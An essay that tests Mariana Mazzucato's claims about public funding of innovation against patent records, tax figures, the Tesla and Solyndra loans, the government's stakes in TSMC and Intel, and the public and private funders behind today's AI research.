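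Professionals seem to give the government more credit than the public does. According to Axios' *The U.S. is losing the global science race* (2023), about 40% of respondents to one survey held the federal government primarily responsible for the country's strength in science and technology, while 23% named private companies and 22% named universities. Taylor (2023) explains in *New Survey Spotlights Concerns about US Research Competitiveness* that the respondents were nearly 2,000 people working in health care, schools, science, national security and business. The group behind the survey wants more federal research funding.

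Commentators have sometimes denied the state recognition outright. Physics Today's *Columnist* describes how *Wall Street Journal* columnist L. Gordon Crovitz gave Xerox "full credit" for the internet in 2012 and allowed the Pentagon only a modest part. His main source was Michael Hiltzik's history of Xerox's research centre. In Scientific American's *Yes, Government Researchers Really Did Invent the Internet*, Hiltzik answers that his book supports the opposite conclusion, that the internet grew out of a government project. Episodes like this show that the story Mazzucato attacks exists, but the polls suggest that most Americans do not believe an extreme version of it. A better test would show people a particular product, such as an iPhone, and ask them to divide the credit for it.

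### Public support that patents leave out

Patents provide another kind of recognition, which has legal consequences. Under the Bayh-Dole Act, a patent on an invention made with a federal grant must name the agency and the grant, and state that the government has rights in the invention. Few members of the public read patents, but researchers use these statements to trace the results of public funding, and officials need them to know which inventions the government may use without paying.

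*Underappreciated government research support in patents* (Kwon, 2024) examined about 84,000 cases in which a patent and a scientific paper describe the same research. Where the research had federal support, 28% of the patents did not acknowledge it. The omission was more common when private companies had a larger stake in the result.

IPWatchdog's opinion article *Claims That Scientists are Underreporting Federal Support on Patents Don't Pass the Smell Test* (2024) objects that a paper may have dozens of authors and list all their grants, while a patent may name only the people who conceived the invention. It adds that some inventors apply for a patent before their federal money arrives. Both points are sound, so some of Kwon's 28% probably broke no rule. They could also explain part of the link with private stakes, since a company's scientist may coauthor a paper with a federally funded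 professor who had no part in the invention.

The article's claim that inventors have no motive to hide public funding is less convincing, because an owner might prefer not to advertise the government's rights in the invention.

Patent owners have also admitted many omissions themselves. *Late disclosures of federal funding in US patents*, a Georgetown University study, found more than 3,000 patents whose owners had acknowledged federal funding late, through an official correction. Many did so after public controversies, rule changes or pressure from campaigners. Knowledge Ecology International, one of the most active campaign groups, lists cases in *Bayh-Dole Obligations to Disclose Federal Funding* (2018, since updated). The list includes a 2020 letter in which DARPA confirmed that it was investigating Moderna for failing to report government funding in patent applications.

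Some faults in how patents report public funding are clerical. Fera (2024) reports in *DOD, VA Need To Improve Award Patent Reporting* that government auditors found no correct award number on 18% of patents from research funded by the Defense Department. Such errors make the money harder to trace, but they are not evidence that anyone meant to conceal it. Studies that trace funding through the text of patents will miss some public support whether the errors are accidental or deliberate. In *The Government Patent Register*, Gross and Sampat (2025) assembled a separate record of government-funded patents, including many that could not be linked to that funding from the patent alone.

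Under-reporting of public support in drug patents may be a smaller problem than it first appeared. An audit in 1999 and an article by Arti Rai and Bhaven Sampat in 2012 had both concluded that patent owners under-report this support. Durvasula, Ouellette and Williams (2021), in *Private and Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, pointed out that such counts can miss statements of public support added by later corrections or made in an earlier patent from which the new one derives. They checked 5,187 patents on drugs approved between 1981 and 2014. Sixteen appeared in NIH's records of its grants' results but had no such statement in their original text. In all 16 cases, the statement was in a correction or an earlier patent.

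That check can't detect an owner who told neither the patent office nor NIH. The corrections also came late, on average more than six years after the patent, compared with under four years for other corrections. The owners of an important patent for the leukaemia drug Gleevec took 18 years to disclose NIH funding.

Better disclosure would improve the historical record but give the government few new claims to payment. Even with the corrections included, Durvasula and colleagues found public support acknowledged in the patents of only about 8% of new drugs. Yet Cleary and colleagues had linked NIH-funded research to every new drug approved between 2010 and 2016. Most of that research gave the government no patent rights in the drug, so companies did not have to acknowledge it in their patents, however much it contributed.

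## Whether taxpayers have been repaid

Taxpayers may have had their money's worth from public research even if the companies whose products rely on it legally owe nothing for it. Many economists think they get it through taxes, jobs, and better or cheaper products. Mazzucato thinks these returns are too small and too easy for companies to avoid, so she wants the state to claim a more direct return.

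### What customers gain

The Yale economist William Nordhaus published the best-known estimate of customers' gains in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). He calculated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total gains from innovation in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to customers, mainly through lower prices.

Nordhaus first compared productivity with profits across American businesses outside farming, and found that companies initially kept about 7% of each productivity gain as profit beyond a normal return on their capital. Nordhaus then assumed that this extra profit shrinks by about 20% a year as competitors catch up, while the productivity gain lasts.

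Suppose a new process permanently saves $100 million a year. The company that invented it makes an extra $7 million in the first year, $5.6 million in the second and less than $1 million by the eleventh. At a discount rate of 9%, those profits are worth about $26 million today and the savings are worth about $1.2 billion, so the company keeps 2.2% of the value of the savings.

The figure probably understates what companies receive for their own contribution. It leaves out the normal return on their capital, and it compares their extra profit with all productivity growth, including growth from public research or better education. The 20% rate was a judgement, and the data end before Google and Apple made their largest profits. Even if the true share were several times higher, customers would still get most of the gains.

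Customers are not the same people as taxpayers, however. De Souza and colleagues roughly estimate that half of the productivity gains from American public research go to other countries. The benefits to customers also don't bring in money for the agency that paid for the research. In *Economic Myth*, Mazzucato calls it "naïve" to treat these benefits and tax revenue as a sufficient reward. She argues that venture capitalists use the profits from their successes to pay for their failures, while public agencies have to ask for more money.

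### What comes back in taxes

Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimates of the returns to research allow a rough test of whether tax revenue covers its cost. In their main estimate, a dollar added to the stock of non-defence research raises national output by $1.71 a year, and the effect fades by about 16% annually. Over time, the extra output totals about $10.70. Federal taxes take about 17% of national output, so the Treasury would eventually collect about $1.80.

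But with a delay of eight years and an interest rate of 5%, the $1.80 is worth about $1 at the time of the spending, so the research roughly pays for itself. If the annual return is 62%, the low end of the plausible range without NASA, the Treasury gets back only about 36 cents. Federal taxes may therefore repay the whole cost of civilian research, but the evidence is too uncertain to establish that they do.

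Much of this tax revenue comes from workers, suppliers and other businesses, so it does not depend on any one company's honesty. In *Public risks, private rewards*, Mazzucato (2014) accepted that repayment through tax is right "in theory", but argued that the companies that profit most pay little tax relative to their income and lobby for lower rates. One of her examples is the patent box, a reduced tax rate on income from patents. She thinks it does little to encourage more research because it rewards a company after the research has succeeded.

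Apple's arrangements in Ireland are the best-known example of tax avoidance by a company that benefited from public research. Two Irish subsidiaries recorded profits from sales across Europe and beyond. Irish tax rulings let them assign most of those profits to "head offices" that had no staff and paid no tax anywhere. The European Commission calculated that one subsidiary paid an effective tax rate of 0.005% on its European profits in 2014. In 2016 it ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion plus interest. A lower court overturned the order in 2020, but the European Court of Justice upheld it in a final ruling in September 2024.

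The case supports Mazzucato's claim that tax can fail to reach the companies that gained most. But the money went to Ireland, which had fought alongside Apple to avoid collecting it, and not to the American taxpayers who paid for GPS. Separately, after Congress changed the law in 2017, Apple said it expected to pay about $38 billion in American tax on profits it had kept abroad. The Treasury received this tax late and at a rate of at most 15.5%, compared with 35% under the old law.

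Mazzucato's critics can reply that governments should fix the tax rules, as Liebreich suggests. The Apple case shows that governments can recover large sums, although doing so took eight years.

### Paying twice for medicines

Mazzucato also argues that taxpayers pay twice for many drugs, first for the research and then through high prices. She says the Bayh-Dole Act gave the government the right to cap the prices of drugs that came from publicly funded research, but that the government has never used it.

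The Act contains no price cap. It lets an agency license an invention to other companies if the owner fails to make it available to the public "on reasonable terms", and lawyers disagree about whether a high price alone counts as such a failure. Even if it does, agencies could use this power for few medicines, because only about 8% of new drugs have patents that acknowledge public support.

Taxpayers fund most of the early science, while companies pay for most of the clinical trials and for drugs that fail. A price that only covers the companies' costs does not charge the public twice for the same work. Mazzucato has a better case when the price far exceeds those costs, but identifying those cases requires data on development costs, which companies seldom publish.

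From 1989, NIH contracts required companies that collaborated with its laboratories to charge a reasonable price for any resulting product. Companies objected, and in 1995 NIH dropped the rule, saying that it had driven them away without benefiting the public. The number of agreements then rose sharply, although part of the increase came from a new, simpler type of agreement. The episode is evidence that vague limits on future prices can deter companies, but it does not show that every limit would.

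### Tesla and Solyndra

Mazzucato's main example of a missed return is a pair of loans that the US Department of Energy supported. One went to the electric-car maker Tesla and the other to Solyndra, a maker of solar panels that went bankrupt in 2011. Mazzucato (2026), in *The state is America’s biggest venture capitalist. Tesla and Solyndra prove it*, an extract from *The Common Good Economy*, complains that the government bore the cost of Solyndra's failure but received nothing from Tesla's success. She is right that it got no share of Tesla's growth. But several of her details conflict with the records:

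| Mazzucato's account | Company filings and other records |
|---|---|
| Nearly identical loan guarantees in 2009, of $465 million for Tesla and $500 million for Solyndra | Tesla signed for a $465 million government loan in January 2010; Solyndra received $528 million in government backing |
| The government would receive three million Tesla shares only if Tesla failed | The government could buy up to 3,090,111 shares at $7.54 each from December 2018, if Tesla still owed it money |
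| Tesla's share price was around $9 in 2009 | The shares began trading on 29 June 2010 |
| The price ranged from $258 to $479 in 2013 | The price ranged from $33.80 to $259.20 in the year to February 2014 |

The 2013 range is wrong, but the $9 may come from a private share sale in 2009, when investors paid the equivalent of about $8.90 for each later ordinary share.

The government's loan to Tesla came with a warrant, a right to buy shares later at a fixed price. According to Tesla's annual report for 2012, the warrant would take effect in stages between December 2018 and December 2022. The number of shares the government could buy at each stage depended on how much of the loan was still outstanding. Early repayment reduced that number, which gave Tesla a reason to repay quickly. If Tesla had failed, the warrant would have been worthless because the shares would have been worthless.

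Tesla repaid the loan on 22 May 2013, nine years early, and the warrant expired. According to Tesla's *Form 10-Q* (2013), the company paid $451.8 million to settle what it still owed, including a $10.8 million early repayment penalty. It raised the money partly by selling new shares. Elon Musk, its chief executive, bought 596,272 of them for $55 million, at the public offering price of $92.24 each.

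If the government could have exercised the warrant that day, it would have gained $84.70 a share, or about $262 million, about half of the $528 million Solyndra had received. At the lowest share price Mazzucato mistakenly gives for 2013, the gain would have been $774 million, more than enough to cover the loss.

The government would have done better by keeping its Tesla warrant longer. The warrant would have covered Solyndra's $528 million once Tesla's shares passed about $178, which they did within nine months. If the government had been able to keep the full warrant until its original expiry date in December 2023, it would have gained roughly $11.6 billion, because two share splits would have turned each share into 15, each worth around $250. This supports Mazzucato's argument much better than her own figures do, but only with hindsight. Tesla came close to running out of money during those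 years, and officials would have had to resist selling.

The loan's original terms also support her argument. The government charged Tesla between 0.9% and 3.4% interest, based on the Treasury's own cost of borrowing, and Tesla valued the warrant at only $6.3 million when issuing it. A private lender would have demanded much more from a young carmaker that was losing money. Congress deliberately subsidized the loans, but the government could have offered the same cheap loan in return for a warrant that remained valid after repayment.

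The loan programme may not have needed Tesla's shares to cover its losses. The Department of Energy's *LPO Portfolio Performance Summary* shows that the loan office had paid out $49.0 billion by September 2025. Borrowers had repaid $17.3 billion of principal and paid $6.2 billion in interest. Actual and expected losses came to $1.03 billion, or 2.1% of the money paid out, and Solyndra probably accounts for about half of those losses.

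The department reports the $6.2 billion before subtracting what the Treasury paid to borrow the money, so it is not profit. The same caution applies to the forecast in Roll Call's *D.O.E. Loan Program That Funded Solyndra ‘Flop’ Will Earn $5 Billion* (2014). The loss rate could also rise, since borrowers still owed about $31 billion. In the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Reins in Over $83 Billion in Biden-Era Loans* (2026), the Trump administration announced that it was restructuring, revising or cancelling most of the loans and commitments it had inherited. By then, though, the programme had lost far less than the publicity about Solyndra suggested.

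### Ways for the state to take a share

Mazzucato doesn't insist on any one method of repayment. The main options pay the public at different times and fail in different ways:

| Method | How the public gains | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Equity stake | Dividends, or a profit when the state sells its shares | Officials become part-owners of companies they also regulate and buy from |
| Royalty | A payment for each sale | Somebody has to trace the product to the research |
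| Repayable loan | Repayment with interest, or only if the borrower earns enough | The gain from a great success is no larger than from a modest one |
| Price limit | Cheaper products for patients or public buyers | Companies may refuse to develop the product |
| Condition on conduct | A promise about jobs, research or buybacks | The promise is hard to value and enforce, and can slow a project down |

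Stanford University's shares in Google show that equity can work well. Larry Page developed PageRank, Google's original method for ranking search results, as a Stanford graduate student, and the patent acknowledges an NSF grant. Stanford owned the patent and gave Google an exclusive licence in return for about 1.8 million shares, which it had sold for $336 million by 2005. Google still grew into one of the world's largest companies, so the stake did not stop private investors from backing it.

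The federal government, which had paid for much of the research, received none of the $336 million. Under the Bayh-Dole Act, the money belonged to Stanford, which had to spend it on research or education after deducting expenses and the inventor's share. The public therefore got a kind of return, but Stanford decided how to use it. The deal was also unusually simple, because one university licensed one important patent to one new company, and nobody could have arranged the same deal for the internet.

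Taiwan's government took a much larger stake in Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design and is now the world's leading chipmaker. When TSMC started in 1987, the government supplied about 48% of the capital and the Dutch electronics company Philips about 28%. Intel and Texas Instruments had declined to invest, and officials had to press wealthy Taiwanese families to provide the rest. TSMC also took on staff and technology from a public research institute. The government later sold most of its shares, but it still owns about 6% of the company, worth tens of billions of dollars.

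TSMC is a better example for Mazzucato than Tesla, because the state invested when private investors were reluctant and negotiated its share at the start. The other shareholders knew the terms before they put in any money. But TSMC is one exceptional success, so we can't use it to estimate what an average public stake would earn.

Royalties and price limits are more likely to stop a project. Suppose a company expects to spend $70 million developing a product and to earn $80 million from sales. A 15% royalty on sales would take $12 million and leave the company with a $2 million loss, so it would abandon the project. A 15% share of the profit would take only $1.5 million, and the company would go ahead. A payment that begins only after a company has recovered its costs is therefore less likely to stop a project. A cap on total royalties, like the one Israel's innovation office uses, also reduces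 the risk.

Companies also object that a public stake taxes their profits twice. If a company makes a profit of $100 million, federal corporation tax takes $21 million, and a government that owns 10% of the shares has a claim on another $7.9 million. But any investor with those shares would have the same claim. If the government paid a fair price for its stake, the $7.9 million is a return on investment, not a tax. The objection is much stronger when the government demands shares for money it had already promised.

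### The conditions in the CHIPS Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside about $53 billion to rebuild chip manufacturing and research in the United States. Mazzucato cites it as an example of conditionality, in which the state attaches terms to public money so that the public's benefit does not depend on taxing profits later. Companies could not spend the grants on share buybacks or dividends. Recipients of more than $150 million also had to plan for their workers' childcare and share part of any unexpectedly high profits with the government.

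Some of these conditions were weaker than they sound. A ban on spending the grant on buybacks achieves little, because a company can spend the grant on a factory it would have built anyway and use the money it saves to buy back shares. The Commerce Department therefore also favoured applicants that promised to limit buybacks in general. It capped the government's share of unexpected profits at 75% of the grant, so even a very successful project would not have repaid the full grant through profit sharing.

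Mazzucato thinks the conditions should have gone further. The wage standards, for example, covered only labourers and mechanics. She would also have required companies to put workers on their boards. Supporters of the "abundance" agenda, who blame slow building in America on too many rules, think the conditions were excessive. In 2023 the journalist Ezra Klein criticised the government for loading the programme with goals that had little to do with making chips.

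The Commerce Department did not finalise its first award for a commercial factory until September 2024, more than two years after the Act became law. The delay fits the critics' account, but the department also had to examine the companies' finances and the security risks, so the childcare rules can't have caused the whole delay. Several companies had started building before they received any money. Mazzucato concedes that too many conditions can "stifle entrepreneurship", but doesn't explain how to judge when there are too many.

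She also cites Bell Labs, which she says grew out of a deal in which the telephone company AT&T reinvested its profits in return for keeping its monopoly. But AT&T set up the laboratory in 1925 by combining its own engineering departments. A better example of a useful condition is AT&T's agreement in 1956 to license its existing patents free of charge, which settled an antitrust case. Watzinger and colleagues found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020) that other companies then built more inventions on those patents, especially young and small companies outside the telephone industry. The public gained usable knowledge without anyone having to calculate a share of the profits.

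### The government's stake in Intel

In August 2025 the Trump administration replaced some of the CHIPS conditions with a stake in Intel. The government paid the company $8.9 billion in outstanding grants, awarded under the Act and a related defence programme, in return for about 10% of its shares. Fortune (2026) reports that the deal covered 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, with no board seat or special right to information. The deal also ended the profit-sharing terms on the $2.2 billion Intel had already received.

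The stake has been very profitable on paper. Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026) put the gain in April 2026 at almost $27 billion. The old profit-sharing rule could have brought in no more than about $5.9 billion, or 75% of Intel's $7.9 billion CHIPS award. Lincicome (2026) reports in *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* that the shares kept rising until June and then fell by almost 40% by August. This implies that the stake was still worth at least about $32 billion in August, but it could be worth much more or less by the time the government sells.

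The financial blog Wolf Street (2025) argues that because the government had already promised Intel the money, taking a stake would leave taxpayers no worse off than a grant if the company failed, and much better off if it succeeded. This is correct about the cash, but because the money was already promised, the stake did not pay for any research or factories beyond those the grants were meant to support. Much of taxpayers' initial gain came from Intel's other shareholders, whose share of the company shrank.

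They may also have had little choice. *Rejection will have consequences* (Stan, 2026) describes documents from a shareholder's lawsuit against Intel's board and the Commerce Department. According to Intel's notes of a call, a lawyer for the department warned the company against "thinking that this is a negotiation". Days earlier, President Trump had called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive. The board's minutes describe the initial terms as unattractive, but the directors approved a deal two days later. Intel's lawyers say that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate payment of the grants. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

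The legal basis for taking shares in exchange for grants is also in doubt, because the CHIPS Act does not expressly allow it. In *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, Taylor-Kale (2026), a former Pentagon official, welcomes the lawsuit as a check on the administration's "elastic" reading of the law. Companies will be less willing to build on the strength of a grant if they come to expect that a later administration will change its terms. That expectation would deter them more than an equity stake agreed at the start, as at TSMC.

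Lincicome, a vice president at the Cato Institute, objects to the political favouritism that has followed the deal. In August 2025 the White House reportedly pressed Apple to make chips in Intel's factories while Apple was asking for an exemption from tariffs, which it later received. Lincicome thinks favouritism does more harm, though less visibly, when it leads investors to put money into companies with political backing instead of more deserving ones. The Cato Institute calculates that Intel would have been worth $268 billion less in August 2026 if its shares had risen only as fast as those of the rest of the chip industry. Some of that difference reflects Intel's own recovery, as Lincicome acknowledges, and nobody can say how much comes from investors' belief that the government will protect the company. If that belief has raised the share price, part of the public's gain on its shares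 comes from favours that take business from Intel's competitors.

The government's promise to be a passive owner offers limited protection. Semafor notes that the government must vote with Intel's board on almost everything, which makes it harder for other shareholders to challenge the directors. A president can also pressure a company without using any votes, through tariffs, permits and contracts. Presidents could do this before the government owned shares, but the government now has a financial reason to favour Intel over other chipmakers.

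Mazzucato has said Trump borrowed only parts of her argument. The Intel deal removed the profit-sharing terms she had praised. It also set its terms after the government had committed the money, whereas she wants governments to agree on terms first.

The Intel stake can repay taxpayers only if the government sells it or Intel resumes the dividends it suspended in 2024. Lincicome doubts that the government will sell, because other investors would take a sale as a sign to leave. By November 2026 the United States owned stakes in 40 companies, and Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, found no plan for selling them.

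## Who paid for the research behind today's AI

In *The Common Good Economy*, Mazzucato extends her argument to AI. She writes that AI is making a few companies very rich, although public investment drove its early development, particularly in speech recognition and neural networks. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of many connections between simple units, and today's chatbots are very large neural networks. Mazzucato adds that agencies such as DARPA "actively shaped the direction and pace of innovation". She concludes that AI should serve broad social goals and that the public could keep a stake in the value it creates.

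Mazzucato gives details only for speech recognition, so that part of her account is the easiest to check.

### DARPA's speech programme

Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, started its Speech Understanding Research programme in 1971 and committed $3 million a year for five years. According to the National Academies, he did so against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. Its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Labs, thought it impossible for a computer to understand human speech. This fits Mazzucato's picture of a public investor who goes ahead when a leading corporate scientist would not. But companies had worked on speech recognition before DARPA did, and Bell Labs researchers were building machines to recognise spoken digits in the 1950s.

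Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words from any speaker. His advisers proposed 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. According to Raj Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, the system also had to follow connected speech, but only on a restricted subject and with a restricted grammar, and it could get the meaning wrong up to 10% of the time. Reddy led the group at Carnegie Mellon University whose system, Harpy, came closest to the goals in 1976. Harpy had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and understood about 95% of test sentences.

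Mazzucato describes this result as near-human recognition of a 1,000-word vocabulary. The vocabulary size is right, but "near-human" is too generous. Harpy only had to choose among the sentences its small grammar allowed, whereas a person can follow a stranger on almost any subject in a noisy room.

She also leaves out that DARPA then ended the programme without paying for the five-year continuation Roberts had planned, and did not fund speech research on a large scale again until 1984, while IBM and other companies carried on. DARPA and the researchers had not agreed in advance on exactly how to test the systems, and some of the agency's managers thought the programme had failed. J. C. R. Licklider, the former head of the computing office, thought it had met its main objectives but had not produced an impressive device.

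The careers of James and Janet Baker show how public and private money alternated. As doctoral students at Carnegie Mellon, the main university in the programme, they built a system called Dragon. It used statistics, including the probability that any two or three words would follow one another, while most speech researchers were trying to give computers rules of English and facts about the speaker. In 1975 the Bakers moved to IBM, where their program took about an hour to decode a sentence. They left in 1979 for an Exxon subsidiary, which soon gave up on speech, and in 1982 they founded Dragon Systems. DARPA contracts helped support the company from 1986, and in 1997 it released a dictation program that could recognise natural speech.

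The Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* calls DARPA's funding critical for speech recognition, and the Bakers' history supports that. Their history also gives Mazzucato a better link to chatbots than the voice assistants she mentions, because a chatbot repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, a much more powerful version of what the Bakers were doing with two or three words. IBM's researchers developed the statistical approach further in the 1970s and 1980s. Claude Shannon of Bell Labs had already modelled English as a series of probabilities in 1948.

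The history is weaker evidence that DARPA chose the direction of the research. DARPA chose the problem, but the method that succeeded differed from most of the work it was funding. The National Academies concluded that funders should support competing approaches, including unfashionable ones, because nobody could have predicted which would work.

### A private start

The idea of AI came from the private sector, although Mazzucato calls the state the "investor of first resort". In 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, worked with Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM to propose a summer workshop on machine intelligence. The Rockefeller Foundation, whose officers were sceptical, gave $7,500, and companies paid for their own researchers. But the US Air Force was already funding the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic and that many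 consider the first successful AI program.

Companies and a charity supplied the first ideas and money for AI, but IBM then lost interest. Around 1960, an internal IBM report argued strongly against broad support for AI. Starting in 1962, DARPA turned a few small projects into a large field. It supplied most of the country's AI funding from the 1960s through the 1990s, often with few conditions. Project MAC, a computing project at MIT, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives.

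Most of DARPA's early AI money went to software that followed explicit rules of reasoning, which is not how today's chatbots work. The funding helped today's AI indirectly, by building university departments and training researchers. To find out who paid for the technology itself, we have to look at its components separately, as Mazzucato did with the iPhone.

### The components of a chatbot

The table covers the main methods, hardware and data behind today's chatbots. It is less exact than a list of phone parts because some entries led to today's chatbots but are not part of them. For example, a text chatbot does not contain ImageNet, but researchers adopted the methods that chatbots use partly because of ImageNet. The rows are ordered roughly by how much public money contributed, from most to least, with web text last because it doesn't fit the scale.

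| Component | What it is | Public money | Private money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron (1958) | An early neural network that learned to recognise simple patterns | US Navy and Air Force | Very little |
| Reinforcement learning | Training a program with rewards, which developers now use to improve chatbots' answers | US Air Force, NSF, Canadian governments | GTE and AT&T; later DeepMind and OpenAI |
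| Neural-network research in Canada | Work that kept the approach going when it was unfashionable | Canadian research councils, and governments through CIFAR | CIFAR's donors |
| Backpropagation (1986) | A way to calculate how each connection should change to reduce a network's errors | US Navy | System Development Foundation |
| ImageNet (2009) | A collection of labelled photographs for training and testing image recognition | An NSF grant to one of its authors | Google, Microsoft, Intel, Yahoo |
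| Programming of graphics chips | Software that lets chips designed for video games do other calculations | DARPA, for Stanford's Brook project | Nvidia and ATI, then Nvidia alone |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | Printing tiny chip features with light of very short wavelength | US national laboratories; Japanese and European programmes | Intel and its partners; ASML and its customers |
| Convolutional networks (1989) | Neural networks that look for the same small patterns across a whole image | Japan's public broadcaster; data from the US Postal Service | Bell Labs |
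| Transformer (2017) | A network design that relates each word in a passage to the others | Canadian grants for an earlier method it uses | Google |
| Large-scale training | Improving models by greatly increasing their size, data and computing power | Very little | OpenAI's donors, Microsoft, Google |
| Web text | The writing from which chatbots learn language | CERN, for the web itself; public websites | Common Crawl's donors; writers and publishers |

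These entries show who paid but not how much each payment mattered. Almost every row includes public money, as with the iPhone, but also private money. The government's contribution ranges from paying for nearly all of the perceptron to supplying envelopes for Bell Labs' network to read.

### Where public money did most

Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory with money from the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force. The Navy presented it to the press in 1958 and made extravagant predictions about it. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of simple perceptrons, and most funders and researchers turned to other approaches.

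Backpropagation removed the main limit by making it practical to train networks with several layers. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that made it popular, and thanked the Office of Naval Research and the System Development Foundation for financial support. The foundation was private, but its money came partly from earlier public spending, because it was funded by the sale of the System Development Corporation, a RAND spin-off whose income came largely from military contracts.

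The grants were probably not essential to the idea. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying calculation in Finland in 1970, and Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks before 1986. Both began as university students, so their work does not suggest that a company would have supplied the method instead.

Reinforcement learning may be the best example of research that began with an official's good hunch. Harry Klopf, an Air Force scientist, thought that individual brain cells act to obtain something like a reward. In the late 1970s the Air Force paid a group at the University of Massachusetts that included Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton to explore the theory. Barto and Sutton developed methods for learning from rewards that arrive long after the actions that earned them. Sutton later worked for the telephone companies GTE and AT&T, then moved to the University of Alberta, where the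 provincial government supported the research. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly by rewarding answers that people preferred, which nobody at the Air Force had planned.

Canada supported neural network research when few other funders were interested. Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987, partly because he was uncomfortable with military funding of American AI research. He took a fellowship from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity supported by the federal government, provinces and private donors. In 2004 CIFAR started a programme under Hinton that brought together researchers including Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Yann LeCun of New York University. The programme mainly paid for fellowships and meetings, while Canadian research councils funded much of the laboratory work.

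CIFAR backed a few good researchers with an unpopular idea. This supports Mazzucato's claim about patient public money, though the money was Canadian and the project had no goal like those of *Mission Economy*. Canadian taxpayers collected only part of the benefit, because American companies hired many of the researchers and sold most of the products.

### Where companies paid for the research

Bell Labs did the most to turn convolutional networks into a working technology. Kunihiko Fukushima had developed a forerunner around 1980 at the research laboratories of Japan's public broadcaster, NHK. LeCun joined Bell Labs in 1988 and trained a network by backpropagation to read handwritten postcodes, using digits from envelopes that the US Postal Service supplied. Banks later used a version to read cheques. AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, broke itself up in 1996, and the group that had brought the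 work to market dispersed, which shows that private funders, too, can leave a promising technology before it reaches its full value.

ImageNet shows that public funders can fail to support an uncertain project. Fei-Fei Li started the image dataset at Princeton in 2007 because she thought image recognition needed far more examples. Her applications for federal grants to build it failed. The 2009 paper acknowledges an NSF grant to one of her co-authors, together with research money from Google, Intel, Microsoft and Yahoo. Companies and universities paid for much of the risky work of building ImageNet, but Li's team took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words that the Navy and other agencies had helped fund.

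The history of graphics chips fits Mazzucato's sequence more closely. Ian Buck and colleagues at Stanford developed Brook, a programming language that let scientists use these chips for calculations unrelated to graphics, with support from DARPA and chip makers. Buck joined Nvidia in 2004 and led the development of CUDA, Nvidia's software for the same purpose, which the company introduced in 2006. Public money helped start the work, but Nvidia and its competitor ATI were already interested in it, and Nvidia took a large risk by spending heavily on CUDA for years before AI brought it many customers.

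These separate lines of research came together in 2012. Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, trained a convolutional network on ImageNet photographs using two Nvidia cards made for video games. The network's error rate in that year's ImageNet contest was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Google bought their three-person company a few months later for $44 million. A publicly funded university had made the breakthrough with a company's chips, a method developed at a corporate laboratory and data that technology companies had helped pay for.

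Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and nearly all leading chatbots have used it or a close relative. The paper's acknowledgements list colleagues but no public funder. The transformer's central method, attention, lets a model give more weight to the words that matter most for the one it is producing. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio had introduced attention for translation in 2014, and they acknowledged support from Canada's research council, its public computing network and CIFAR. Google's researchers showed that a network could rely on attention almost entirely, which made it much faster to train on many chips.

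Private research on the transformer also benefited competitors. Google paid for the work and published it, and within a year OpenAI had used the design in its first GPT model. Google invested even though rivals could copy the result, which gives some support to Kealey's claim that companies have their own reasons to do science. But Google was unusually rich and had large translation and search businesses that could use the result, so we can't assume that most companies would do the same.

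OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with private donors, and raised $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. It then bet that a much larger model would learn abilities that smaller ones lacked, and released GPT-3 in 2020. Success was uncertain, and public funders took almost none of the direct risk. Mazzucato's description of businesses that wait until returns are in clear sight does not fit this stage well.

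Common Crawl, a charity that the entrepreneur Gil Elbaz founded in 2007, copies billions of web pages and gives them away. Its collection supplied about 60% of the text mixture that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The web itself came from CERN. But most of the value of this text lies in what people wrote, and neither governments nor AI companies had paid most of them to write it. These writers are easy to overlook in an argument over whether the state or companies deserve the reward.

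### When public funders withdrew

Public funding for AI has not been steady. The periods when it fell are useful because they show whether private money took its place.

| Withdrawal | What private funders did |
|---|---|
| Neural networks lost favour after 1969 | Very little; a few researchers continued, mostly at universities |
| Britain cut AI research after a critical report in 1973 | Very little until a new public programme began in 1983 |
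| DARPA ended its speech programme in 1976 | IBM and others continued the research |
| DARPA reduced basic computing research in the 1990s | Companies put existing AI methods into products |
| The US government cut funding for extreme ultraviolet lithography in 1996 | Intel and other chip makers took over much of the cost |

In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department's basic research to work with a direct and apparent military use. DARPA's main AI centres kept most of their money, but the agency demanded more reports and quicker results. In Britain the mathematician James Lighthill, who was not an AI researcher, wrote a sceptical report on AI in 1973. The report prompted an American review, after which DARPA moved money away from robotics.

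DARPA returned with much larger sums in 1983, when it announced the Strategic Computing Program, a plan to spend $1 billion over ten years. Total federal AI funding rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. The programme also attracted venture capital. Much of it went to expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists, and to the costly computers that ran them. The market for those computers soon collapsed as cheaper machines improved. Expert systems remained useful for narrow tasks but often failed when circumstances changed. DARPA's budget for basic information science then fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

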